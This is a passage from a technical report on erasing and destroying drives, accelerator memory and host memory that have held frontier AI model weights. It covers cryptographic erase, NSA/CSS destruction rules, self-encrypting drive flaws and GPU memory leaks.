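| Cryptographic erase | Replaces the key that encrypts the data | All the encrypted data | Seconds |

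Overwriting is a poor method for erasing flash drives because it is slow and wears them out, and many don't support it. When the drive does the overwriting itself, it can reach its spare capacity, which the host can't.

A purge then goes roughly like this:

1. Staff take the drive out of service and read its list of capabilities, which shows the actions it supports.
2. They send the Sanitize command with the action they have chosen.
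3. The drive starts work and refuses ordinary reads and writes until it has finished. If someone cuts the power, it continues when the power returns.
4. Staff read the drive's sanitize log. While the operation is running, the log gives its progress as a fraction of 65,536. Afterwards it records success or failure.
5. If the operation failed, the drive normally stays closed to ordinary use until a later attempt succeeds. Staff can allow a less strict exit when they send the original command, but for weights they shouldn't.

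The log also has a flag that shows whether anyone has written data to the drive since the last successful purge. An inspector can plug in a stored drive a month later and check that it is still empty, although this check relies on the drive's own record.

The Circular Drive Initiative (2024), an industry group that promotes the reuse of drives, recommends purging with a technique from IEEE 2883, checking the log, and then reading the drive through its normal interface. The last step may not show whether the flash was erased, because the drive's map is usually empty after a purge, and when the host requests an address that isn't in the map, the drive can return zeros without reading the flash. Version 2.1 of the NVMe specification (2024) added an optional state in which the host can read the memory's actual contents before the drive clears its map, but this still depends on the firmware to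 fetch the right pages.

The San Diego study shows how much these checks might catch. Of Wei and colleagues' twelve drives, eight reported that they supported the built-in erase command of the time. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the erasure had worked. Of the other seven, only four erased reliably. Two had a bug that usually left almost all the data in place, but they correctly reported that the command had failed. The last drive reported success even though all its data was intact and a computer could still open its file system.

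The host would have caught two of the three bad drives by reading only the log, and the third by reading the drive afterwards, so the Circular Drive Initiative's procedure would have found all three. But both checks would miss a less crude failure, in which a drive erased everything the host could address and left a terabyte of spare capacity untouched.

Seven drives are far too few to show how common such faults were, even in 2011, and none of them used NVMe. But the study shows that a manufacturer could sell a drive that reported an erasure it hadn't carried out.

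None of this helps with a drive that no longer responds to commands. Staff can't purge it, so they have to destroy it.

### How cryptographic erase works

A self-encrypting drive generates a random data key internally and uses it to encrypt everything it writes. It does this from the factory, whether or not anyone sets a password. Most users never notice because the drive also decrypts the data when reading it.

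If the owner sets a password or connects the drive to a key-management server, the drive also gets a wrapping key. The wrapping key encrypts the data key, and the drive stores only the encrypted version. The owner can change the password without rewriting the whole drive, because the drive only has to re-encrypt the same data key.

To erase the drive cryptographically, the firmware destroys the data key and creates a new one. Destroying a key so that nobody can recover it is called zeroization, and NIST SP 800-88 now recommends doing it in line with ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic equipment. Zeroization is harder if the key is in flash. Writing zeros to an address there leaves the old key in an old page, just as it does with a piece of the weights, so the drive has to erase the physical cells.

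Most self-encrypting drives use XTS-AES encryption, which in its stronger version has a 64-byte key. When a host cryptographically erases a drive holding the 1 TB model, the drive destroys the key but keeps about a trillion bytes of encrypted weights. If the host then issues a block erase, the drive removes those too.

| On or off the drive | After cryptographic erase | After a block erase as well |
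|---|---|---|
| The weights, in encrypted form (1 TB) | Present but unreadable | Gone |
| Old pieces in spare capacity | Present but unreadable | Gone |
| Pieces in blocks that fail to erase | Present but unreadable | Present but unreadable |
| The data key (64 bytes) | Gone | Gone |
| A copy of the key, if someone made one | Still there, and enough to read the weights | Still there, but with almost nothing left to read |

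Using cryptographic erase and block erase together protects against the failure of either one. A failing block may survive the block erase, but its contents are useless without the key. If a copy of the key survives, the block erase has still removed nearly everything it could decrypt. The 2014 edition of SP 800-88 already suggested an optional block erase after a cryptographic one on some flash drives. The block erase takes a few minutes, and there seems to be no good reason to skip it for frontier weights.

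### When it fails

After a cryptographic erase, any data that was written to the drive unencrypted is still readable. This is rarely a problem with self-encrypting drives, because they encrypt from the first write, but it can be a problem if the host uses encryption software instead. If staff copied the weights to a drive before turning the software on, the software may have encrypted every file it could access, but an unencrypted copy may remain in the drive's spare capacity.

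The key must also be hard to guess. According to BitRaser, Revision 2 requires at least 128 bits of security strength. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. But a key can be 128 bits long without being that strong. If a faulty random number generator could produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys (about a trillion), a computer trying a million a second would test them all in 13 days. Nobody can detect this flaw from the encrypted data, which looks just as random with a bad key as with a good one.

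A wrapping key derived from a password creates a further weakness. If an old, wrapped copy of the data key survives on the drive, a thief who knows or guesses the password can unwrap the data key and read the weights. BitRaser's summary therefore says that staff must sanitize all the related keys, including the wrapping keys and any keys or secrets from which the drive derives them.

Cryptographic erase requires that no copy of the key survive, and this is the condition hosts are most likely to break. Organisations back up keys because losing one means losing the data. If a host keeps the data key on a key-management server, backs the server up every night and stores each backup for 90 days, then 90 backups still contain the key when the host destroys the live copy. The erase is complete only when the last of those backups expires, and only if nobody has made another copy in the meantime.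 According to BitRaser, NIST therefore warns that the technique may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up the key, deposited it with a third party or stored it outside the drive.

### Keys from outside the drive

Even so, NIST has not ruled out keys managed outside the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard say the final text clarifies when they are potentially acceptable. This matters for weights in object storage, because finding and purging every drive that holds a fragment is slow, and some of those drives will have failed already. If the storage system encrypted the whole model under one key before splitting it up, destroying that key makes all the fragments unreadable at once, including those on drives that no longer respond to commands. BitRaser describes cryptographic erase as the only viable method for virtual storage, where the customer doesn't know which physical drives hold the data.

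Cryptographic erase doesn't remove stray copies of the weights, however. The server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and if a crash dump then writes them to another drive, that copy isn't encrypted with the original key.

An external key could also give the developer some control from outside the building. Chandramouli and colleagues mention a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, for drives that use keys from several parties for both access and erasure. If the developer held one of these keys, the host couldn't start the drive without it. The developer could also make a retired drive unreadable by destroying its key, even if the host had lost track of the drive.

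This would be better than trusting the host to erase everything, but it has limits. The developer would have to send its key to the drive each time the drive started, which is difficult at a site with no outside connection. The host could copy the weights while they were unlocked. The developer would also need some evidence that the drive hadn't kept the key, which is hard to get remotely.

### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

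In *Self-Encrypting Deception*, Meijer and van Gastel (2019) examined how well drives handle their keys by reverse-engineering the firmware of several internal and portable flash drives, which three manufacturers had made between 2014 and 2018. For many of the drives, they could recover all the data without the password.

On some drives, the password had no mathematical connection to the data key, and the wrapping key described in the manual did not exist. The firmware compared the password with a stored value and, if they matched, used a data key it could already access. The researchers changed the firmware to accept any password.

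A fault in Samsung's 840 EVO drive matters more for erasure. The drive stored its key information in an area where it moved data around to spread wear. When the owner set a password, the drive wrote a new, protected version of the data key, but the unprotected version could remain in an old page.

Meijer and van Gastel tested password protection rather than erasure, and a drive with a worthless password check might still destroy its data key properly when it receives an erase command. Most of the drives were also consumer models, which a data centre is unlikely to use for frontier weights. The 840 EVO fault is more relevant to erasure, because a drive that loses track of old keys when the password changes might do the same during an erase. The study is also good evidence that manufacturers made basic mistakes in code that outsiders couldn't see. Microsoft seems to have agreed, as in September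 2019 it changed Windows so that BitLocker, its disk encryption, used software by default instead of relying on the drive.

Independent testing helps, but it has missed flaws. BitRaser's summary favours self-encrypting drives with modules validated under FIPS 140, the US government's testing scheme for cryptographic equipment. In 2010, the German security company SySS unlocked several manufacturers' USB sticks that had passed an earlier version of these tests. The PC software sent every stick the same unlocking message, whatever the password was. The encryption was sound, but the certificate didn't effectively cover the part with the flaw.

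### What happens if the thief waits

A thief who steals a cryptographically erased drive has all the weights in encrypted form and can keep them indefinitely. Connolly notes Revision 2's caution that advances such as quantum computing could make cryptographic erasure insufficient for data that stays sensitive for a long time.

A sudden break of AES seems unlikely. Cryptographers have tried to break it for more than 25 years without coming close, and quantum computers would probably weaken it much less than public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate without first sharing a secret. However, some key-management systems use public-key encryption to send or store data keys. If the thief copied a data key encrypted this way, a future quantum computer might decrypt it without breaking AES.

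Standards bodies have also become more careful about how much data one key should protect. Chandramouli and colleagues report that the 2025 revision of IEEE 1619, the standard for XTS-AES, recommends at most 1 TiB per key and sets a hard limit of 256 TiB. They say most self-encrypting drives may need to change. The 1 TB model just fits within the recommendation, since a TiB is about 1.1 TB, but a full 7.68 TB drive with a single key far exceeds it.

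They also say that large drives carry a high risk of someone finding the key by brute force, which seems too strong, because more data doesn't make a 256-bit key easier to guess. The better-known problem is that two 16-byte blocks among a very large number may coincide in a way that reveals something about their contents. By the usual estimate, the chance of one such coincidence in 256 TiB of data is about one in two trillion (2⁸⁸/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁴¹). The new limits are sensible, but a host with an older drive doesn't need to treat the weights on it as exposed.

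The thief is much more likely to succeed through a forgotten copy of the key than through a mathematical discovery that breaks the encryption. An administrator may find the key on an old backup tape in a few years, or hackers may break into the key-management server's archive. The host may not know that either has happened.

### What has improved since 2022

IEEE 2883, published in 2022, gave manufacturers and hosts common requirements for clear, purge and destroy on modern drives. Chandramouli and colleagues report that the NVMe specification and the Open Compute Project's specification for data centre drives now refer to it for purging. The Open Compute Project is a group in which large data centre operators agree on hardware designs. A host that buys drives to these specifications can demand a purge that meets a published standard.

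IEEE has since added 2883.1 (2025), which helps organisations choose a method. Two other relevant documents were unfinished in January 2026. P2883.2 covers cloud and virtual storage, where a hosted model's fragments are. SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, had already listed it among the working group's projects. P3406 will contain detailed requirements for carrying out purge and destruction.

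Engineers are also trying to make keys less dependent on the drive's main firmware, where Meijer and van Gastel found many mistakes. Chandramouli and colleagues say that L.O.C.K., the Open Compute Project's key-management design, includes erasure using fuses, which are tiny elements in a chip that can change state only once. A drive that protects its keys with a secret stored in fuses can destroy the secret by permanently changing the fuses, which avoids the problem of old copies in flash.

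Testing has improved less than the standards have. Blancco says that ADISA, a certification body for the disposal industry, has certified its erasure product against both Revision 2 and IEEE 2883. This certification is useful, but it doesn't cover the firmware of every drive that receives the software's erase command. In August 2024, the Circular Drive Initiative still had third-party audits and firmware checks on its roadmap as ways to increase trust.

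Repeating the San Diego study on current data centre drives would help, but it would be harder now. Most good drives encrypt their data, which makes erasure quick and thorough but also harder for outsiders to check, because the data looks random both before and after the key is erased. Researchers would need to inspect the firmware or get the manufacturer to let them turn the encryption off.

Chandramouli and colleagues list "What constitutes 'proof' of sanitization?" among the field's open questions, and two of the three wrote the US government's sanitization guidelines. They also ask how clear and purge differ, and whether resistance to advanced laboratory techniques should remain the threshold for purge. If future standards lower this threshold, a contract that requires "purge" without defining it could end up requiring less than it does now.

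A developer can avoid some of this by naming the steps in its contract with the host. For each drive that has held weights, the contract could require a cryptographic erase followed by a block erase under IEEE 2883-2022, a saved copy of the sanitize log with the drive's serial number, and a list of every place the encryption key has been. It could also require the host to destroy any drive that fails a step or leaves the site. Most hosts could do all of this with equipment they already have, except perhaps list the key's locations, which many would struggle to do.

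## Destroying media under the NSA/CSS rules

After a purge, the host usually still has a working drive. NSA's rules for drives and tape are meant to leave nothing that anyone can use again. They are in Policy Manual 9-12, the *Storage Device Sanitization Manual*, whose current edition dates from February 19, 2026. (NSA issues it together with the Central Security Service, its link to the armed forces' codebreakers, hence "NSA/CSS".)

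NSA tells staff to remove any label that shows a device's previous use or classification, destroy the device by a method approved for its type, and mix the debris. An official then reviews whether the remains can leave as unclassified waste.

| Device | Methods NSA approves |
|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Disintegration in a listed machine, or incineration above 500°C |
| Ordinary hard disk | Degaussing followed by bending the platters; disintegration in a listed machine; or incineration above 670°C |
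| Hybrid drive (a hard disk with added flash) | Disintegration in a listed machine; separating the circuit board and treating each part by its own rule; or incineration above 670°C |
| Heat-assisted magnetic drive (HAMR) | Incineration above 670°C |
| Magnetic tape | Degaussing; disintegration into pieces of about 2 mm; or incineration above 650°C |

NSA can add methods through its Evaluated Products Lists (EPLs) of machines that have passed its tests, so staff need the current lists as well as the manual.

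### Magnets, fire and blades

A hard disk stores data in a thin film of magnetic grains on its platters. The drive reads the data by detecting the boundaries between patches of grains that point in different directions. A degausser applies a strong magnetic field to the whole drive, which removes these boundaries. It also erases the position markings that the manufacturer wrote on the platters, so the drive can no longer steer its heads.

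The field has to overcome the film's coercivity, which is its resistance to a change in the direction of its magnetization. Security Engineered Machinery says in Recycling Today that a listed degausser it makes produces 20,000 gauss and sanitizes hard disks with a coercivity of up to 5,000 oersteds and tapes of up to 2,800. In air, one gauss corresponds to one oersted, so the field is four times what the most resistant of those disks should need. Some margin is useful because the field isn't equally strong throughout the drive.

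A hard knock or a temperature above 48.9°C can permanently weaken a permanent-magnet degausser, and pulse degaussers weaken with repeated use. NSA requires a test before each session.

Degaussing does not erase flash memory, which stores data as electrons trapped in an insulating layer. A steady magnetic field pushes only on moving charges. A degausser's pulse might induce enough current to break the drive's controller, but this would make matters worse, because the drive would appear dead while the weights were still in its memory chips.

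NSA warns that some hard disks and solid-state drives look identical at first glance, so it would be easy to mistake one for the other. It also treats any data centre hard disk made after 2012 as a potential hybrid, which probably includes every hard disk in a building full of current AI hardware.

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) drives store more data by using a magnetic film with a much higher coercivity than that of conventional drives. A laser heats each spot for about a nanosecond so that the head can write to it, and the spot regains its coercivity as it cools. A degausser doesn't heat the film, so its field is too weak to erase it. NSA says that hard disks made after 2020 may be HAMR drives, and that HAMR drives sold in the United States carry a laser-safety statement on the label. The largest hard disks on the market use HAMR, and object storage favours large disks, so a host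 may need an incinerator for the disks that hold the most fragments of the model.

NSA does not explain its choice of temperatures, but the physics suggests some reasons. Aluminium, a common material for platters, melts at 660°C, just below the 670°C limit. The iron-platinum film in HAMR drives loses its magnetization before it reaches about 500°C. In flash, heat lets the trapped electrons escape. By the industry's usual formula for testing how long flash keeps its data (the Arrhenius equation, with an activation energy of 1.1 electronvolts), flash would leak as much charge in about six milliseconds at 500°C as in a year at 55°C. Nobody fitted the formula at such temperatures, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the margin is enormous. Silicon melts only above 1,400°C, so a chip can come out of the fire intact but with its data erased.

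NSA (2026) stresses in its April EPL for hard disks that deformers, the machines that bend or punch platters, don't sanitize a disk on their own. Deforming a platter doesn't erase its data, but it makes the platter much harder to read if the degausser was weak. It also shows that somebody has processed the disk, since a degaussed disk looks like an untouched one, but it doesn't show that they degaussed it first.

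A disintegrator's blades cut a drive until the pieces are small enough to fall through a screen, but they don't erase the data on those pieces.

### Changes since the 2014 edition

The 2014 edition of the NSA/CSS rules only "highly recommended" bending the platters of a degaussed disk (NSA, 2014). The December 2020 edition made it compulsory, and the current edition keeps the requirement. The 2014 edition gave no temperatures for incineration. It required solid-state drives to be burned to ash, but hard disks only had to be heated until their platters were visibly deformed.

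The 2014 edition also set a nominal particle size of 2 mm for both hard disks and solid-state drives. The current manual gives that size only for tape and leaves the limits for other media to the EPLs, so NSA can tighten those limits without reissuing the manual.

The 2014 edition did not mention hybrid or HAMR drives, so a technician who followed it today would degauss a HAMR drive, perhaps bend it, and wrongly believe the job was done. The hard disk EPL of October 2025 (NSA, 2025) already required HAMR drives to be incinerated, before the February manual did, and applied the same rule to microwave-assisted (MAMR) drives, a related design. The April 2026 list and the current manual do not mention MAMR drives, so a host that owns any should ask NSA before degaussing them.

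A contract should therefore name the edition by date or require whichever edition is current. The manual doesn't give the date of the edition it replaces, because NSA left the placeholder "DD Month YYYY" unfilled.

### No listed machine for grinding hard disks

A maker gets a machine onto an EPL by submitting it to NSA for evaluation. If the machine passes, NSA adds it to the next update, as NSA's *Vendor Information* explains, and approves it for material up to top secret, including compartmented intelligence. NSA says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a guarantee that the machine will keep performing. Because blades wear and screens tear, a host should measure the debris periodically.

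The October 2025 hard disk list had one disintegrator, the GigaBiter GB21. The April 2026 edition still has the heading and the table, but the table is empty. NSA did not give a reason on the list.

As of April, disintegration was an approved method for ordinary hard disks, but no machine on the list could do it. Hosts could instead degauss and bend their disks, or burn them. The list had 20 disk-bending machines (deformers) still in production. Federal rules normally let a site keep using a delisted machine for up to six years unless NSA decides otherwise, so a site that already had a GB21 did not necessarily have to stop using it. Solid-state drives have a separate list.

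Incineration is the only method NSA approves for all the drives in the table, but few data centres have an incinerator. If the host has to send intact HAMR drives to an incinerator elsewhere, the weights leave the guarded building before they are destroyed, so staff should at least erase the drives first.

### Who has to follow the manual

The manual binds only NSA and CSS elements, contractors and personnel, so it does not itself bind most hosts of a frontier model. NSA gives the EPLs the same scope and tells other government contractors to follow the guidance of the agency that oversees their security.

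The NSA/CSS methods also apply through other rules, the broadest of which is the government-wide regulation on classified information. Under eCFR's *Standards for security equipment*, agencies have had to use equipment from an Evaluated Products List (EPL) since January 1, 2011. The fuller text at FindLaw applies this requirement to any destruction method that an EPL covers. A companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Destruction*, requires agencies to destroy classified information so completely that nobody can recognize or reconstruct it, and lists burning, melting and pulverizing among the usual methods.

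Defense Department sites also follow volume 3 of DoD Manual 5200.01, on protecting classified information. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a copy of a department inspection checklist, shows how that volume and NSA's rules work together. Inspectors check that staff sanitize classified drives under current NSA guidance before the drives leave or go to a less classified system. Overwriting is not enough in either case. This checklist and the one in STIG Viewer's *Destruction of Classified and Unclassified Documents, Equipment and Media* (2026) both cite NSA's manual as the "Declassification Manual", a title NSA had dropped by 2014.

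Intelligence Community Standard 500-34 covers electronic waste at intelligence agencies, and NSA cites it as one of the documents its manual follows. Private companies with classified contracts come under 32 CFR part 117, the industrial security rule, which the Pentagon's inspectors cite alongside NSA's manual. The Energy Department has its own rules for nuclear weapons data, so Venado's drives may go to the same destruction machines under those rules.

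The Pentagon's checklist also allows staff to clear a classified drive by overwriting it and then reuse it in the same classified environment. If it is a flash drive, the weights could survive in its spare capacity while it serves an unrelated project. The same guards would still protect the drive, but the host's records might no longer link it to the model.

None of these rules covers a developer's unclassified weights in a commercial data centre. The developer can write NSA's methods into its contract with the host, and a commercial destruction company can buy a listed machine. But the host has much less to fear from breaching that contract than from mishandling classified material.

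### How much of a model fits on a 2 mm fragment

Recent flash chips store very roughly 15 to 30 gigabits per square millimetre. At a mid-range density of 20, a 2 mm square of chip (4 mm²) holds 80 gigabits, or 10 GB, which is 1% of the trillion-parameter model from earlier.

NSA already specified 2 mm in 2014, when the densest flash held about one gigabit per square millimetre, or about half a gigabyte on a 2 mm piece. The size limit has not changed, but the capacity of a piece that size has grown about twentyfold. A modern hard disk platter is less dense than modern flash and holds about 1 GB on each side of a 2 mm piece.

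The flash figure could be higher, because manufacturers stack chips inside a package. A stack of 16 is often little more than a millimetre high, so a fragment 2 mm along each edge could contain a piece of every chip. That fragment would hold 160 GB, or 16% of the model. The blades probably break up most stacks, since each chip is thinner than a human hair, but a limit on edge length does not guarantee that they will.

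These figures assume that every cell held weights. If the 1 TB model was the only data on a 7.68 TB drive with 8.8 TB of flash, an average single-chip fragment would hold only about 1.1 GB of weights, a ninth of its capacity. The chips in that drive have a total area of about 3,500 mm², enough for 880 fragments, and the drive probably spread the model across most of them.

Reading data from a fragment of a flash chip would be extremely difficult, because the fragment has lost most of the circuits that an intact chip uses to select a row of cells and sense their charge. A laboratory would have to measure the cells directly, removing hundreds of layers one at a time without disturbing the charge in the next layer. Researchers have used electron microscopes to read bits from older flash, which had a single layer of cells, but there seems to be no published case of reading data from a broken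 piece of modern flash.

Reading the cells would also take a long time. At three bits per cell, 80 gigabits fills about 27 billion cells, each holding one of eight levels of charge. A laboratory that measured a thousand cells a second would need ten months for one fragment. It would then have to undo the drive's scrambling, and error correction might fail wherever the fragment had lost part of a page. Even if all of this worked, the laboratory would recover only 1% of a model, which is too little to run.

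The risk from a single fragment is very small today, but it might grow because fragments last and measuring instruments improve. NSA and its foreign counterparts may know of better techniques than the published ones.

Encryption reduces the risk much further, because the fragment of a self-encrypting drive holds ciphertext. To read it, a thief would need the key, which takes up just 64 bytes, probably on a different fragment, and no longer exists if staff cryptographically erased the drive first. A thief who had the key and the addresses of the fragment's blocks could decrypt it without the rest of the drive, because XTS-AES encrypts each 16-byte block separately. Particle size matters most for a drive that failed before anyone could erase it, especially if the drive did not encrypt its data.

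NSA also requires staff to sanitize devices in bulk where feasible, and says the debris should be mixed. If a host grinds one drive that held weights together with 99 that held other data, the batch produces about 88,000 flash fragments. Only about 880 of them come from the drive that held weights, and they look the same as the rest.

Mixing helps much less when every drive in the batch held the same model, as may happen when a host retires a row of identical servers. Each handful of debris then contains weights, and a thief has a hundred chances to find any given part of the model. The host should mix these drives with others that never held the model.

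A developer can also ask for smaller pieces. The international destruction standard ISO/IEC 21964 limits each piece to 0.5 mm² in its strictest class for electronic media, an eighth of the area of a 2 mm square. At the same density, the part of such a piece that comes from one chip would hold 1.25 GB.

### Should verified erasure replace destruction?

When a host destroys a working drive, it loses the drive's resale value and has to buy a replacement, which takes a lot of energy and materials to make.

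Cigent, which sells storage security products, argues in *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction* for erasing drives, and says that requiring their destruction is no longer the best way to protect data. It concedes that standard erase commands, including NVMe's Sanitize and Format, often gave inconsistent results in studies, and says these findings led NSA to insist on destruction. This concession is more persuasive than the argument because it goes against the company's interest.

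Cigent proposes verifying the erasure. A check independent of the drive would be enough, but verification normally goes through the same firmware that did the erasing. Nobody outside the manufacturers can say how much better today's drives are at erasing data than the ones in the San Diego study.

Destruction also has weaknesses. A drive may wait weeks to be destroyed, and the debris has no serial number to show which drive was shredded. A thief could shred a cheap drive and steal the valuable one unless a witness checked the serial numbers first.

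Almost everyone who argues about whether to erase or destroy drives has a financial interest in the answer. Erasure companies earn money when hosts erase drives, and makers of shredders and degaussers earn money when hosts destroy them. Drive makers have mixed interests, because a destroyed drive may lead to a new sale, but their largest customers want to resell used drives and some makers refurbish drives themselves. NSA has no product to sell, but it also does not pay for the drives that other organisations destroy under its rules.

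A rough calculation favours destroying drives that have held frontier weights. Suppose a working drive would sell for $1,000 after a purge and the weights are worth $200 million, about the training cost that RAND quoted for Gemini Ultra. Destroying the drive is then worthwhile if it prevents a leak more than once in 200,000 cases. If one purge in a hundred fails unnoticed, and one drive in a thousand reaches a buyer who can read the chips, the risk is one in 100,000, twice the break-even rate. Both probabilities are invented, and if either were ten times too high, selling the drive would be the better choice. But the weights of a current model are probably worth far more than $200 million, and a leak would also harm people other than the developer.

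The host loses the $1,000, but the developer gets most of the benefit, so a developer that wants its host to destroy drives should offer to pay for them.

A host can avoid much of the waste by purging a drive, reusing it inside the same secure site until it wears out, and destroying it then, when it has little resale value. This keeps most of the benefit of reuse without relying on the purge to protect the weights from outsiders.

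Transfer drives are harder to reuse. Because NSA's methods destroy the media, a policy it has since replaced limited magnetic and solid-state media to a single data transfer (NSA, 2019). A developer that delivered a new model every month to a site with this rule would use up at least twelve drives a year, which would cost far less than the site's armed guards.

### Emergency destruction

NSA wrote the manual for routine disposal, when staff have time to test the degausser and mix the debris. The manual does not cover the emergency procedures in CNSSI 4004.1, a 2008 instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems on destroying and protecting classified material and communications security (COMSEC) equipment. At a site that holds AI weights, an emergency might be an armed attack on the building or a military takeover, which RAND includes in its list of ways to steal weights.

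People destroy media badly when they have not prepared for it. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and had to land on Hainan Island, China. The crew had well under an hour to destroy the classified equipment on board. They used a fire axe and hot coffee, among other things, and a good deal of classified material survived.

A data centre could not destroy its drives in an hour with the routine methods. NSA requires a listed deformer to bend a disk's platters within 30 seconds. At 30 seconds per disk, one machine would need more than eight hours for 1,000 disks, and staff would first have to pull each disk from its rack and degauss it. An incinerator or a disintegrator would be no quicker.

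Cryptographic erase is much better suited to an emergency. If the host keeps the weights encrypted under one external key, staff can destroy the key within seconds and then cut the power to the servers, whose memory holds decrypted weights. Intruders would then get only ciphertext from the drives, provided nobody had kept a copy of the key on site.

Deciding to destroy weights should be easier than deciding to destroy most secrets, because the developer has other copies. After a false alarm, the host would have an outage until a new copy was delivered. The agency's own data may be irreplaceable, and if it is encrypted with the same key as the weights, the person in charge may hesitate to destroy the key until it is too late. With separate keys, the host can destroy the key for the weights at the first serious alarm and wait to see whether the other must be destroyed too.

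## Clearing the memory of accelerators and servers

Erasing or shredding a server's drives does not clear its other memory. An eight-accelerator machine has about a terabyte of HBM, often twice as much host memory, and dozens of small chips that keep data without power. Hosts are reluctant to destroy these parts because a single accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars. They rely instead on software to clear the memory between users, and on cutting the power before the machine leaves.

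### How weights reach the accelerators

The server copies the weights from host memory into HBM over PCIe, the connection between its main processor and its accelerators, and the weights then stay in HBM. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights from thieves on a running server, describes HBM as a fixed store that doesn't change while the model runs. *Gleam* (2026), a system for sharing accelerators over a local network, uses this to find weights automatically. It classes a block of memory as weights if the block still has its original contents when the program releases it.

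A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, called experts. The host can put different experts on different accelerators instead of splitting the model only by layers. Pieces of a larger model may cross NVLink, which connects accelerators in a rack, and the network cards that connect racks to each other.

According to *CloakLM*, serving software usually puts the weights in large unbroken regions of an accelerator's memory, in the order it loads them. Someone who copied that memory would therefore have little trouble finding the weights.

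Loading a model can also leave a copy in host memory, because operating systems normally keep recently read files in spare memory in case a program needs to read them again. On a server with 2 TB of host memory, the whole 1 TB model from earlier could stay there for weeks after loading, unless the operator turns this caching off or empties the cache. Each accelerator holds only an eighth of the model, so host memory may be the better target for a thief.

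### When a job ends

Weights can remain in an accelerator's memory after the program using them ends. The driver, the software that controls the accelerator, marks the program's memory as free but may leave the old contents in place, much as an operating system does with a deleted file.

| Event | What happens to weights in HBM |
|---|---|
| The program exits | The driver frees the memory, and clears it either then or before giving it to another program, if at all |
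| The program crashes | The same, but the system may also write a crash dump to a drive; a program that hangs keeps its memory |
| The driver resets the accelerator | The firmware may clear the memory or leave it alone |
| The server restarts without losing power | Firmware often overwrites them, because memory with error correction needs a known starting value |
| Someone switches the server off but leaves it plugged in | They normally decay, but the management controller and some network cards keep running |
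| Someone removes all power | They decay, like everything else in volatile memory |

Host memory also keeps old data while a program is running. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put unique markers in their prompts to a model running on a GPU, then searched the server's host memory. They found nine markers straight after a request, and all sixteen after two more. After the serving program ended, they found none in the memory it had used. This doesn't prove that the prompts were overwritten, because ending the program also removed the map that the search relied on.

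Clearing memory between users is easier than sanitizing it before release. The next user can only run programs on the machine, so the host only has to ensure that no program can read what the previous user left. After release, a stranger may own the machine and be able to open it, change its firmware or take it to a laboratory.

### Leftovers between programs

GPUs have often failed to clear memory between users. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* lists several attacks that worked because the GPU gave a program memory without first erasing the previous program's data. In one, researchers recovered images that another program had processed. Vendors have since patched many of these flaws.

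Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a newer case in a smaller kind of memory. A GPU has many compute units, and each has a small, fast "local memory" on the chip, where programs keep values they are about to reuse. The researchers ran one program that filled local memory with a marker value, and another that read local memory without writing to it first. If the second program read the marker, the GPU was leaking data. The reading program could be less than ten lines long and needed no special privileges.

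The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google later found it on some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the researchers saw no leak on the Intel hardware they tested.

The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a graphics card for PCs, leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran a GPU program. A small language model with seven billion parameters runs such a program for each of its roughly 33 layers, so one query leaked about 181 MB. About 80 MB of this was weights, far too little to rebuild the model but enough to identify it. The researchers could then download the same public model and use the rest of the leaked data to reconstruct its answers to another user.

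That last step wouldn't work with a secret frontier model, because there is no public copy to download. The leak would still expose what the customer was asking, which a government customer may care about more than the weights.

Imagination released a fix in December 2023, but Apple and Qualcomm had fixed only some of their devices by the time Trail of Bits published its findings in January 2024. An open-source driver for AMD GPUs already wiped local memory after each program, but this was inadequate because the wipe was a separate job and an attacker's program could run before it. To prevent this, the GPU has to finish the program and the wipe as a single step.

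AMD's fix, described in its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, is an optional mode that stops programs from running side by side on one GPU and clears registers (the processor's smallest, fastest storage) between programs. It slows down some workloads, and AMD leaves it off unless an administrator turns it on. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024. The bulletin now lists versions for four AMD data centre accelerators, the MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X, although the MI210's firmware update arrived only in June 2025. A developer whose model runs on these chips should ask whether the host has switched the mode on.

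The simplest defence is to give each model a whole server, so that no one else uses the machine until the host reassigns it. This may be harder at a place like Los Alamos, where researchers from three laboratories share a supercomputer. Clearing memory does not protect a model that is still running, and *GPUBreach* (2026) reports an attack in which one program read the weights of another on the same GPU.

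### What a reset clears

AMD's bulletin doesn't cover HBM, where nearly all the weights are. Vendors offer more for clearing HBM as part of confidential computing, in which the hardware blocks the host's software from accessing a customer's program and data. NVIDIA says its H100 accelerator wipes its memory when the host resets it after a confidential session, before another customer can use it. The wipe depends on firmware that outsiders can't inspect, though the accelerator can sign a report of which firmware it is running (attestation).

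Outside confidential mode, a host shouldn't assume that a reset clears HBM unless the vendor documents this for that model. The host can test it by filling the memory with a known pattern, resetting the accelerator and reading the memory before writing anything. If the pattern is still there, the reset doesn't clear the memory. If the pattern is gone, the driver may have zeroed the memory just before giving the test program access, so the test shows only that an ordinary program can't see the old data.

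Confidential computing also protects much less against someone who physically holds the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and their draft calls for tamper protection around accelerator memory because data there is unencrypted during computation. They also write that on Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation after the H100, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, so the accelerator can't enforce it alone.

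### NSA's one-hour rule

NSA's manual lets staff sanitize DRAM, unlike flash, by removing all power, including backup batteries. It allows the same method for SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, and for volatile FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips that reload their configuration each time they start. The main text of the February 2026 edition states that sanitization happens within 60 minutes of losing power, but a reference table at the end gives one hour as the minimum, so staff should wait the full hour. NSA also tells staff to unplug the equipment and then hold down the power button to drain the capacitors before taking it apart.

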